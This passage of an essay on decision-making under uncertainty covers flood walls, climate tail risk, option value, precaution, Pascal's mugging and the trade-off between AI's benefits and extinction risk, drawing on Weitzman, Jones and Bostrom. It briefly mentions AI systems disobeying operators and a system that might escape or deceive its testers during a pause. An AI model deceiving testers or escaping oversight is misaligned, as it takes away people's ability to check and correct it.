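Someone who calls a scenario preposterous without giving a number is still claiming that its probability is very low, and that claim needs evidence as much as "one in four" does. Stating a probability in words can also hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed to this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

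Criticizing the decimal points in these estimates is fair, but the large differences between estimates matter. Someone who says 25% and someone who says 0.1% disagree about the world, and each can explain which steps of the argument they accept. Pinker's own suggestion of betting on verifiable predictions would help. Nobody can collect on a bet about extinction, but people can bet on what AI will be able to do in two years or how often it will disobey its operators, and their success would be some evidence of whose judgment to trust.

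### Who has to prove what?

Each camp wants the other to carry the burden of proof. Sceptics say that anyone who predicts something unprecedented should have to show that it is coming, while worried people say that anyone who builds something potentially lethal should have to show that it is safe. Both principles are reasonable. Scientists apply the first to new claims, and drug regulators apply the second to new medicines.

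The principles don't conflict, since one is about what to believe and the other is about what to allow. A regulator can refuse to approve an untested drug without claiming that it is poisonous, and a jury can acquit for lack of proof without finding that the defendant is innocent. People use a burden of proof to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and which side should bear it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The burden of proof doesn't justify concluding that AI is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous, or that AI will kill us because nobody has proved it safe.

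When the question is what to believe, the burden of proof should depend on the evidence for each claim, rather than fall entirely on one camp. Given AI's progress over the last few years, people who expect it to stop improving soon should explain why. People who say that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity still have to make most of their case.

### When the charge of false balance is itself mistaken

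People worried about AI sometimes accuse journalists of false balance for giving sceptics equal time, and sceptics can make the same complaint about coverage of extinction. Balance is false only if there is a consensus, or at least if the evidence clearly favours one side. Only a tiny minority of climate scientists, for example, dispute the consensus on the cause of recent warming.

On some questions about the climate, the evidence doesn't clearly favor one side. In 2021 the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely warm the planet by between 2.5 and 4°C, and it could not rule out more than 5°C. A reporter who quotes two scientists disagreeing about the chance of such high warming is describing a real dispute. A critic who calls this "false balance" is treating an open question as if it were as settled as others in climate science.

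The same distinction applies to AI. In the 2024 survey of researchers that Alexander describes, 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. A programme that presented experts as evenly split on the value of such research would be misleading. But researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely, so a programme in which two of them disagree about it isn't falsely balanced, even if one turns out to be badly wrong.

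A consensus can be wrong too. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren thought bacteria were responsible, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of them and developed gastritis. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005. A strict rule against airing minority views would have kept them out of the news when they most needed coverage.

The same openness did harm when British newspapers covered the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Hilton, Petticrew and Hunt (2007), who interviewed parents about the controversy, argue that the reports made the evidence for a link look as strong as the evidence against it. Both minorities challenged a medical consensus, so a rule that only counted experts would have treated them alike. But Marshall and Warren had found the bacteria in most of the ulcer patients they examined, and other doctors could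 check this finding. The MMR claim began with a study of twelve children that had no comparison group, and large studies later found no link. Reporters who described this evidence could have covered both minorities without suggesting that they were equally likely to be right.

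## Why a middle estimate need not give a middle policy

Suppose both camps' evidence is equally good and the truth most likely lies near the midpoint. The framing's last step, from a middle estimate to a moderate policy, can still fail because erring in one direction may do much more harm than erring in the other.

### How high to build a wall

Imagine that the river town's two camps have settled their differences and agree on a forecast. The next big flood is as likely to rise more than two metres as less, and there is about a two-thirds chance that it will rise between 1.2 and 3.3 metres. (The height has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is two metres and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5.)

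Each metre of wall costs £1 million, and each metre of water above the wall does £20 million of damage. An unneeded metre of wall wastes £1 million. A missing metre costs the town £19 million, which is the £20 million of damage minus the £1 million saved by not building it.

To find the best height, imagine raising the wall a centimetre at a time. Let *a* be the cost of each unit of under-preparation, *b* the cost of each unit of over-preparation, and *p* the chance that the flood stays below the current top of the wall. Another centimetre is worth adding as long as the expected cost of leaving it out is greater than the expected waste:

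a × (1 − p) > b × p

The two sides are equal when p = a/(a + b), so the town should build a wall that has an a/(a + b) chance of being high enough. Statisticians call that height the a/(a + b) *quantile* of the forecast. Here a/(a + b) is 19/20, so the town should build to the 95% quantile, about 4.6 metres.

| Cost of a missing metre : cost of a wasted metre | Best chance of the wall being high enough | Best height | Best height if the forecast is less certain |
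|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 19 | 5% | 0.9 m | 0.4 m |
| 1 : 3 | 25% | 1.4 m | 1.0 m |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 2.8 m | 3.9 m |
| 19 : 1 | 95% | 4.6 m | 10.4 m |

The middle forecast gives the best wall only when the two mistakes cost the same. If building too low costs 19 times as much as building too high, the expected cost of mistakes is about £11.1 million with a two-metre wall and £3.5 million with a 4.6-metre one. Unequal costs can also favour the optimists, as they did for the wall that protected only a field. If the ratio is reversed, the best wall is less than a metre high. An argument based on unequal costs therefore has to show which mistake is worse.

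In the last column, the median is still two metres, but the standard deviation of the logarithm is twice as large. This makes the best wall at 19 to 1 more than twice as high. Two people with the same best guess can therefore reasonably want very different walls if one is less sure of it.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the rule to work from the 1970s and expresses it through the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss without protection, which is 1 to 20 for the town. Electricity grid operators can use the rule to decide how much reserve power to hold when some of their supply depends on the weather.

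Even the best single forecast depends on how much harm errors do. As *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains, the median is best if the harm grows in proportion to the error, and the mean is best if it grows with the square of the error. For this flood the mean is about 2.3 metres. It is still wise to keep the forecast separate from the decision. If a forecaster raises the estimate for safety without saying so, and an engineer then adds a safety margin, the town pays twice for the same precaution. Someone who wants a 4.6-metre wall should still say that the water will probably rise about two metres.

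### The dismal theorem

The quantile rule assumes that every extra metre of water does the same damage. In a catastrophe, the harm may grow much faster than that. On river B, which has the fat tail, each size of flood added £100,000 a year to the expected loss, and the total was finite only because no flood did more than £1 billion of damage. If there were no limit on damage, and floods ten times as damaging were always only ten times as rare, the expected loss would be infinite.

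In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that climate change might have this structure. His result, which he called the "dismal theorem", has three steps.

1. *Not knowing the spread of outcomes gives the forecast a fat tail.* Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve. If we know its average and standard deviation, an outcome five standard deviations above the average has about a one in 3.5 million chance. If we have to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance rises to about one in 3,700, because the true spread may be much wider than those ten suggest. More data make the tail smaller, but no finite amount makes it thin.
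2. *People are strongly averse to ruin.* Economists usually assume that an extra pound is worth more to someone who has less. In a common version of this assumption, cutting people's consumption to a tenth makes an extra pound worth 100 times as much to them, and cutting it to a hundredth makes it worth 10,000 times as much. There is no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. *The harm grows faster than the probability shrinks.* In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has the fat tail. With ten observations, twenty successive tenfold falls in consumption are only about a thousand times less likely than ten, but they make an extra pound 10^20 times as valuable. Adding up probability times value therefore never gives a finite total.

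Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything it produces to limit warming even slightly. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by setting a floor on consumption, below which civilisation counts as dead. The floor depends on how much people value survival. In one of his examples, a catastrophe that ends life has a 0.5% chance of happening, and survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption. People should then be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. That figure falls to 33% if survival is worth 100 times current consumption, and to 5% if it is worth ten times. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show which of these values is right.

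The economist Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that total ruin is infinitely bad. If ruin were infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

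Nordhaus also pointed out that a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite, because that also depends on how averse people are to risk. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The distribution of these falls had a fat tail, but by his calculation the expected loss would be infinite only if the usual measure of risk aversion were at least 4, and economists commonly use 2 or 3. This is useful evidence, but a collapsing country can still receive trade and aid from the rest of the world, which would not be possible if the whole world were collapsing.

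Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the size of the climate tail. Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these figures "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C. The IPCC's 2021 range of 2.5 to 4°C suggests that such extremes are much less likely, although Weitzman's figures also allowed for gases that thawing ground might release.

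Nordhaus's most important objection for policy is that the theorem does not include policies. Suppose the worst asteroid strikes would do infinite harm, but nobody could prevent them. The expected loss would be infinite whatever people did, so it would give them no reason to choose one policy over another. Anyone who uses a tail risk to argue for a policy has to show that the policy would reduce that risk.

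In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) removed the infinity by assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption can become very large but not infinite. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The figures below were calculated from his formulas with different limits on that value. They give the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, which would be 1 without warming. A higher figure means that society should pay more to limit warming.

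| Warming beyond which the value stops rising | Thin-tailed forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 8°C, the thin-tailed forecast justifies slightly more action than the fat-tailed one. It gives a 22% chance of at least 3°C of warming, compared with 16%, and this difference matters more when the most extreme warming counts for less. A fat tail therefore does not necessarily justify drastic measures.

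But the right-hand column also supports Weitzman's answer in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argues that the infinity is easy to remove, but that the result then depends on where the limit is set, and nobody has observed a world 10 or 20 degrees warmer. Raising the limit from 8 to 20°C nearly doubles the fat-tailed figure but hardly changes the thin-tailed one.

Pindyck and Nordhaus are right that a fat tail alone doesn't determine how much to spend, but Weitzman is also right that the amount can depend heavily on outcomes far from the middle estimate, about which there are hardly any data. Nordhaus accepts that such outcomes can be extremely important, and in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) he found no universal rule for when to rely on cost–benefit analysis.

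Weitzman describes his position as "a middle ground between two extreme positions", which are abandoning cost–benefit analysis and carrying on with it as usual. His reasons for it don't depend on the extremes. He wants economists to run the calculation under many assumptions about catastrophes, trust the conclusions that hold up, and tell politicians which ones don't.

### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

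Two mistakes often do unequal harm because people can undo one and not the other. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between preserving a redwood forest and logging it. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why waiting can be the better choice.

Logging the forest now would bring in £80 million, then £120 million from using the land in a second period. Keeping the forest would bring in £20 million from visitors now. In the second period, the forest would be worth £300 million if its plants yield valuable medicines and £40 million if they don't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the owner will know which is true before the second period begins.

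| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Log now | 80 + 120 = £200 million |
| Commit to preserving it for good | 20 + (300 + 40) ÷ 2 = £190 million |
| Wait, then decide | 20 + (300 + 120) ÷ 2 = £230 million |

Someone who compared only the first two choices would log the forest. Waiting is better because the owner will learn whether the forest is valuable before deciding to keep it or log it, not because waiting is a compromise between the two. The gain from waiting, here £30 million, is called quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through a similar example.

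Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker will learn something in the meantime, and learning has value only if they can still change course. If the forest's owner expected to learn nothing, waiting would be worth £190 million, and logging now would be better. Frazier's pilot schemes and expiry dates for AI laws are ways of waiting and learning, so both conditions apply to them.

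Irreversibility is a reason for caution only when the loss is also serious. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, and so in a sense is every afternoon spent playing tennis.

Irreversible losses can result from taking precautions as well as from not taking them. By Weitzman's estimate, about a fifth of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after a thousand years, which is a reason to cut emissions before knowing exactly how bad warming will be. But if warming turns out to be mild, nobody can recover the money spent on replacing power stations early, which is a reason to wait. People can also die because a useful technology was delayed.

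Weighing these losses against each other means asking how large each one is, how long it lasts and how soon better information will arrive. Sunstein concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of deeper emissions cuts. The answer would be different for sulphur dioxide, which leaves the air quickly once the pollution stops. Waiting for better information makes sense only when the delay does little harm, and in an epidemic that doubles every few days, a delay of a few weeks can do a great deal of harm.

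### The risks of precaution

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulating anything that might be dangerous, even without evidence that it is likely to do significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Restricting fossil fuels, for example, may lead a country to build more nuclear power stations, which have their own dangers.

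Precautions can kill people directly, a risk that "better safe than sorry" overlooks. As Hurricane Rita approached Texas in 2005, millions fled the coast in extreme heat. Many more Texans died in the evacuation than from the storm's wind and water. Those who died evacuating included 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. The evacuation order may still have been right, since the storm could have hit Houston directly.

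This is a good argument against counting only the risks of inaction. It doesn't support a middle policy, though, because Sunstein says the strong principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and "everything in between", and even a moderate evacuation has risks. Accepting his objection means counting the harm done by precaution too, which makes *b* larger in the quantile rule. If *b* is then about as large as *a*, the best policy is to prepare for the median forecast, but if *a* is still 19 times as large, it is to prepare for an outcome far above the median.

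Sunstein doesn't reject precaution altogether. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he agrees that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, and he compares some precautions to insurance.

Moderates can also argue more generally from diminishing returns. A smoke alarm is cheap and prevents many deaths, whereas rebuilding a wooden house in concrete is expensive and prevents few more. People should keep adding precautions until the next one costs more than the harm it would prevent, which usually means stopping well short of doing everything possible. This often leads to a policy between the extremes, at a point that depends on the costs and benefits of each precaution.

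### Splitting resources, and half a bridge

The economist Charles Manski has argued for dividing resources between options. In his example, a new disease will kill everyone who doesn't receive effective treatment. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but not which one. If everyone gets the same treatment, everyone could die, whereas giving each treatment to half the population ensures that half survive.

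Manski uses a rule called *minimax regret*, which is to choose the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome if people had known the truth in advance. In this example, giving everyone the same treatment risks needlessly losing the whole population, while splitting them between treatments limits the loss to half the population.

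The best split need not be equal. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The old treatment saves 500 of them, and a new one would save somewhere between 300 and 900. The hospital may lose up to 400 people it could have saved if everyone gets the old treatment, and up to 200 if everyone gets the new one. Giving the new treatment to two-thirds of the patients limits the greatest regret to about 133. An equal split would leave it at 200, the same as giving everyone the new treatment.

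Minimax regret is useful when nobody can estimate how likely each outcome is, but it discards useful information when those probabilities can be estimated. If 300 and 900 were equally likely, the new treatment would save 600 patients on average, and a hospital that wanted to maximize that average would give it to everyone. Even then, there are reasons to split patients between the treatments. Losing an entire population may be more than twice as bad as losing half of it, and comparing the two groups shows which treatment works better, so later patients can get it. Manski recommends adjusting the split as such evidence comes in.

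The argument also works only if each share of the resources does some good on its own. That is true of a medicine, since half the doses can treat half the patients, but not of a bridge, which nobody can cross when it is half built. Suppose a whole bridge costs £20 million, and there is a 50% chance that a factory will open on the far bank. The bridge will be worth £60 million if the factory opens and nothing if it doesn't.

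| | Factory opens | No factory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bridge | +£40 million | −£20 million | +£10 million |
| Half a bridge | −£10 million | −£10 million | −£10 million |
| No bridge | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Building nothing is better than building half a bridge, whether or not the factory opens. If half the council wants the bridge and the other half doesn't, tossing a coin would be a much better way to decide than building half of it.

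Half a bridge is obviously useless, but other ineffective half-measures are harder to recognise. A firebreak with a gap may let the whole fire through. If a ban on a dangerous activity covers only half the firms capable of it, the work may simply move to the other half. Before settling on a moderate policy, people should ask what the first half of the effort achieves, since it may provide most of the protection, as with smoke alarms, or almost none, as with a firebreak.

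### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Unequal stakes can justify preparing for an unlikely disaster. But if only stakes mattered, anyone could justify anything by describing a large enough disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold it with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to use magic powers to reward Pascal enormously the next day if he hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however small a probability he gives it, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive.

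Nordhaus's asteroid raises the same problem, and Pindyck's solution, a limit on how much any outcome can matter, would also protect Pascal from the mugger. But it is again hard to decide where to set the limit. A low limit treats a disaster that kills a billion people as no better than one that kills everybody, while with a high limit the mugger could still persuade Pascal by promising more.

Another solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Most of us do this every day, but small risks can add up. If 10,000 laboratories each had a one in two million chance of starting a deadly pandemic, each could ignore its own risk, even though their combined risk would be about 0.5%. A threshold therefore has to apply to the combined risk.

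A third solution is to trust a promise less the larger it is. Someone who claims to control the fate of a trillion people should have to provide much better evidence than someone who claims to control the fate of ten. Philosophers haven't agreed on how quickly trust should fall, or on any complete solution. Handing over the wallet might also anger a second magician, and without evidence Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the reward. An argument for precaution therefore needs some evidence that the danger is real and that the precaution would reduce it.

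Most concerns about unlikely catastrophes involve much larger probabilities than a Pascal's mugging does, although critics sometimes apply that label to any such concern. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that the IPCC uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities from 0 to 5%, a range that includes most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes. The 1.7% and 10% midpoints for existential risk from AI are far higher than the mugger's odds, as is the sceptical group's 0.12%, or about one in 830.

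The problem can return when someone asks what they can achieve alone. One person's £100 donation may have less than a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is fairly likely. A government has far more influence. If a £1 billion programme reduced the risk of human extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would save eight million lives on average, at £125 each, not counting future generations. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that the programme would reduce the risk by that much, and its supporters would need evidence.

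## Do extreme benefits cancel extreme harms?

The estimates compared so far were mostly of harm. People debating AI also contrast the possibility that it will cure most diseases and make everyone rich with the possibility that it will kill everyone. Subtracting the harm from the benefit can make AI seem mildly good, mildly bad or not very important.

Even if extreme benefits and extreme harms cancelled exactly, they would still deserve a lot of attention. Suppose a new dam is equally likely to earn a river town £100 million or cost it £100 million. The average result is zero, the same as if the town built nothing. But raising the chance of the gain from 50% to 51% would be worth £2 million on average, so the town should be willing to pay £1 million for an engineer who could do that.

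### Comparing routes

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, objects to subtracting the chance of extreme harm from the chance of extreme benefit. Many of the researchers she surveyed in 2023 gave substantial chances to both very good and very bad outcomes. She often hears people count someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of utopia as "net positive on AI". Grace compares this to driving to a new job at 200 mph because there is only a 10% chance of dying in a crash and a 30% chance that the job will transform your life. The job may well be worth having, but you could also get there at a normal speed.

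She thinks that talk of "P(doom)" encourages the mistake, because it suggests that AI carries one fixed risk however people build it. It would be clearer to give the probability of catastrophe for a particular route to advanced AI. The figures below are made up, with extinction counted as 0, an ordinary future as 1 and utopia as 10.

| Route | Extinction | Ordinary future | Utopia | Average value |
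|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Fast | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.60 |
| Slow and careful | 4% | 64% | 32% | 3.84 |
| Slow, but a reckless rival gets there first | 22% | 52% | 26% | 3.12 |

The careful route is better than the fast one, even though the fast route looks excellent to someone who compares it only with having no advanced AI. If utopia counted as 100, the careful route would be worth 32.6 and the fast one 30.6. Survivors have a one in three chance of utopia on every route to advanced AI, so the best route is the one with the lowest risk of extinction. Making utopia more attractive doesn't change that, because the people who expect the most from AI also have the most to lose from extinction.

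One reader replied to Grace that no available route resembles driving at a normal speed, because a pause might let a less responsible organisation build superintelligence first, and even unusually thoughtful policies might only halve the risk. This objection is serious because, in the table, the fast route is safer if slowing down has more than a one in three chance of letting the reckless rival win. But halving a 10% risk of extinction would still save 400 million lives on average, so the reader's own estimate is a strong argument for those policies.

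Another reader pointed out that optimism can favour waiting. Someone who trusts people to solve the safety problems eventually has a good reason to give them time, whereas someone who expects a war or a reckless rival to ruin everything anyway has more reason to gamble on AI now.

### When opposite unknowns cancel

A moderate might answer that nobody knows enough to fill in such a table, so the unknown benefits and harms cancel out. This is sometimes good reasoning. The *principle of indifference* holds that if your evidence favours none of several possibilities, you should consider them equally likely. For example, if you know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, you should give heads a 50% chance.

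Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, asks when this principle can deal with the unforeseeable effects of our actions. Helping an old lady across the road delays you both by a few seconds, which delays other people and eventually changes which children some of them conceive. One of those children might be the ancestor of a murderous dictator, but so might a child conceived because you didn't help. For every such story there is an equally plausible one with the actions swapped, so the possible dictators give you no reason to help or not to help.

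The actual effects almost certainly won't cancel. If you toss a coin 100 times, winning £1 for each head and losing £1 for each tail, you will end up about £8 from zero on average. After 10,000 tosses, it will be about £80. Your expected winnings are still zero, because you have no reason to expect a gain rather than a loss. Greaves argues that unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, which is all you need when deciding whether to help the old lady.

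Some philosophers reject the principle of indifference altogether because the probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, extinction gets a 50% chance as one of two possible futures, but 20% as one of five. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle has limits, and that the old lady example falls well within them.

She calls such cases *simple* cluelessness. In *complex* cluelessness, there are reasons to expect one action to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of the other action, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets, which protect children from malaria. Saving a child's life affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, but they aren't symmetrical. Greaves says that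 no plausible principle requires us to give two claims equal probability just because the arguments about them are inconclusive.

AI seems much more like the bednets example than the old lady example. The case for expecting cures rests on what AI already does in biology, and the case for expecting a loss of control rests on how AI systems pursue goals. Evidence can strengthen one case without affecting the other, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they balanced.

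Greaves tentatively explores whether people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a slowdown letting the reckless rival win is anywhere from 10% to 60%. Slowing down is better at the bottom of that range, and going fast is better at the top. On a permissive rule, both choices are acceptable because neither is worse across the whole range. On a strict rule, neither is acceptable, which gives little help to someone who has to choose. Greaves also allows that a sceptic may be right to settle on a best estimate and act on it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her paper, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. That would make it even harder to assume that unknown benefits and harms cancel.

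### How much risk would the benefits justify?

Sometimes the choice may be between using a technology and doing without it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how large a risk of extinction AI's benefits could justify in that case. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any point and keep what it has gained. Jones made up these figures to illustrate the trade-off.

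Society should keep running the AI as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

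How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit. If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
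|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. A moderate who averaged the two policies for γ = 1 would run the AI for 20 years. But if the annual risk is 1.5%, halfway between the two risks, the formula gives less than seven years.

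Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies at once, or growth speeds up and the death rate may also halve, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
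|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, if a year of life today is worth 6, unlimited wealth would raise that value only to 7, which would justify at most a one in seven chance of death, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of the gain anyway, which lowers the figure to 7%.

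The value of longer lives has no such ceiling in the model. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and at that rate halving the death rate makes a life a third more valuable. That gain would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer. So extreme benefits can outweigh a large risk of extinction, but whether they do depends much more on whether AI extends life than on how rich it makes people.

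The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to distinguish the two: people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but not for extinction.

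Jones also acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until its risks can't be reduced any further, and only then ask whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Grace's objection applies to anyone who skips reducing the risks first. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. After correcting a coding error in 2025, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

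Someone who would accept the gamble should still pay to improve the odds. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending was. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

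### Delay costs lives

The comparison of fast and slow routes left out the people who would die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, a ten-year delay might lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. This is the best argument for speed, and whether it outweighs the argument for safety depends largely on whose lives count.

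In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our region of the universe loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even without counting computer-simulated minds. He nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

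In his more recent paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who are alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would have 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then increase average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

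The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and from counting 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. It therefore shouldn't be read as the risk people ought to accept. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

He therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The best delay depends on today's risk and on the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

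| Risk of extinction today | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research saves more of people's expected lifespan than a year of ordinary deaths takes away. If the risk of killing everyone falls by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile at about 19%, so even people who started at 80% should launch at that point. Valuing later years less makes longer delays more attractive. With a 3% annual discount, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately.

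The best delay also differs between people. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about four years for someone with 60 years left, and no delay for someone with 10. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry, although many of them would presumably accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake.

Counting future people makes a far bigger difference. The first delay below is Bostrom's, and the other two follow from assuming that humanity could last a billion years. All three start from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

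| Whose lives count | Best delay |
|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 months |
| Everyone who might ever live | 160 years |
| The same, if other dangers carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction until superintelligence ends them | 29 years |

The 160-year delay comes from waiting until another year of research would reduce the risk by less than one in a billion, which is the share of the future lost to a year's delay. Two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still want delays that differ by more than a century. A compromise of about 80 years would give the person who cares about future people nearly all the safety they want, but the other person would almost certainly die before the delay ended.

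Bostrom didn't simply change his mind between the two papers. In 2003 he already thought that someone who cared mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed. In 2026 he left the interests of future people for later work and stressed that his models don't by themselves support any policy. Most of us care to some degree about both existing and future people. If future people are as numerous as Bostrom suggests, giving them even a little weight strongly favours safety, though we can reasonably doubt that we can predict our effects on people millions of years from now.

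A real pause could also go wrong in ways that these delays don't include. Bostrom warns that it could move development to less scrupulous countries, lead to a permanent ban, or allow computing power to build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. It says this would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though a smaller risk than on the current path.

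Bostrom suggests going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can test the actual system. That would be a good reason to save most of the delay for the end if the system is safe enough to test. But a pause at that point might come too late if the system could escape or deceive its testers.

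## Why the middle attracts people, and how advocates exploit it

Few people work out a loss function or a best delay before taking a view on a danger. Many just prefer the middle option, and psychologists have found the same preference in people choosing cameras and calculators. Advocates can exploit this preference by shifting one end of a debate, which also shifts the middle.

### The compromise effect

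Suppose a shop sells a basic camera and a better one, and half its customers choose each. If it adds a third camera that is better still and more expensive, most of the people who buy it can be those who would otherwise have chosen the basic one, though we might expect it to draw more from the better one, which is more similar. Simonson and Tversky (1992) found this in *Choice in Context*. They offered 106 students two Minolta cameras and another 115 the same two plus a more expensive model, with pictures and prices from a real catalogue.

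| Camera | Price | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer |
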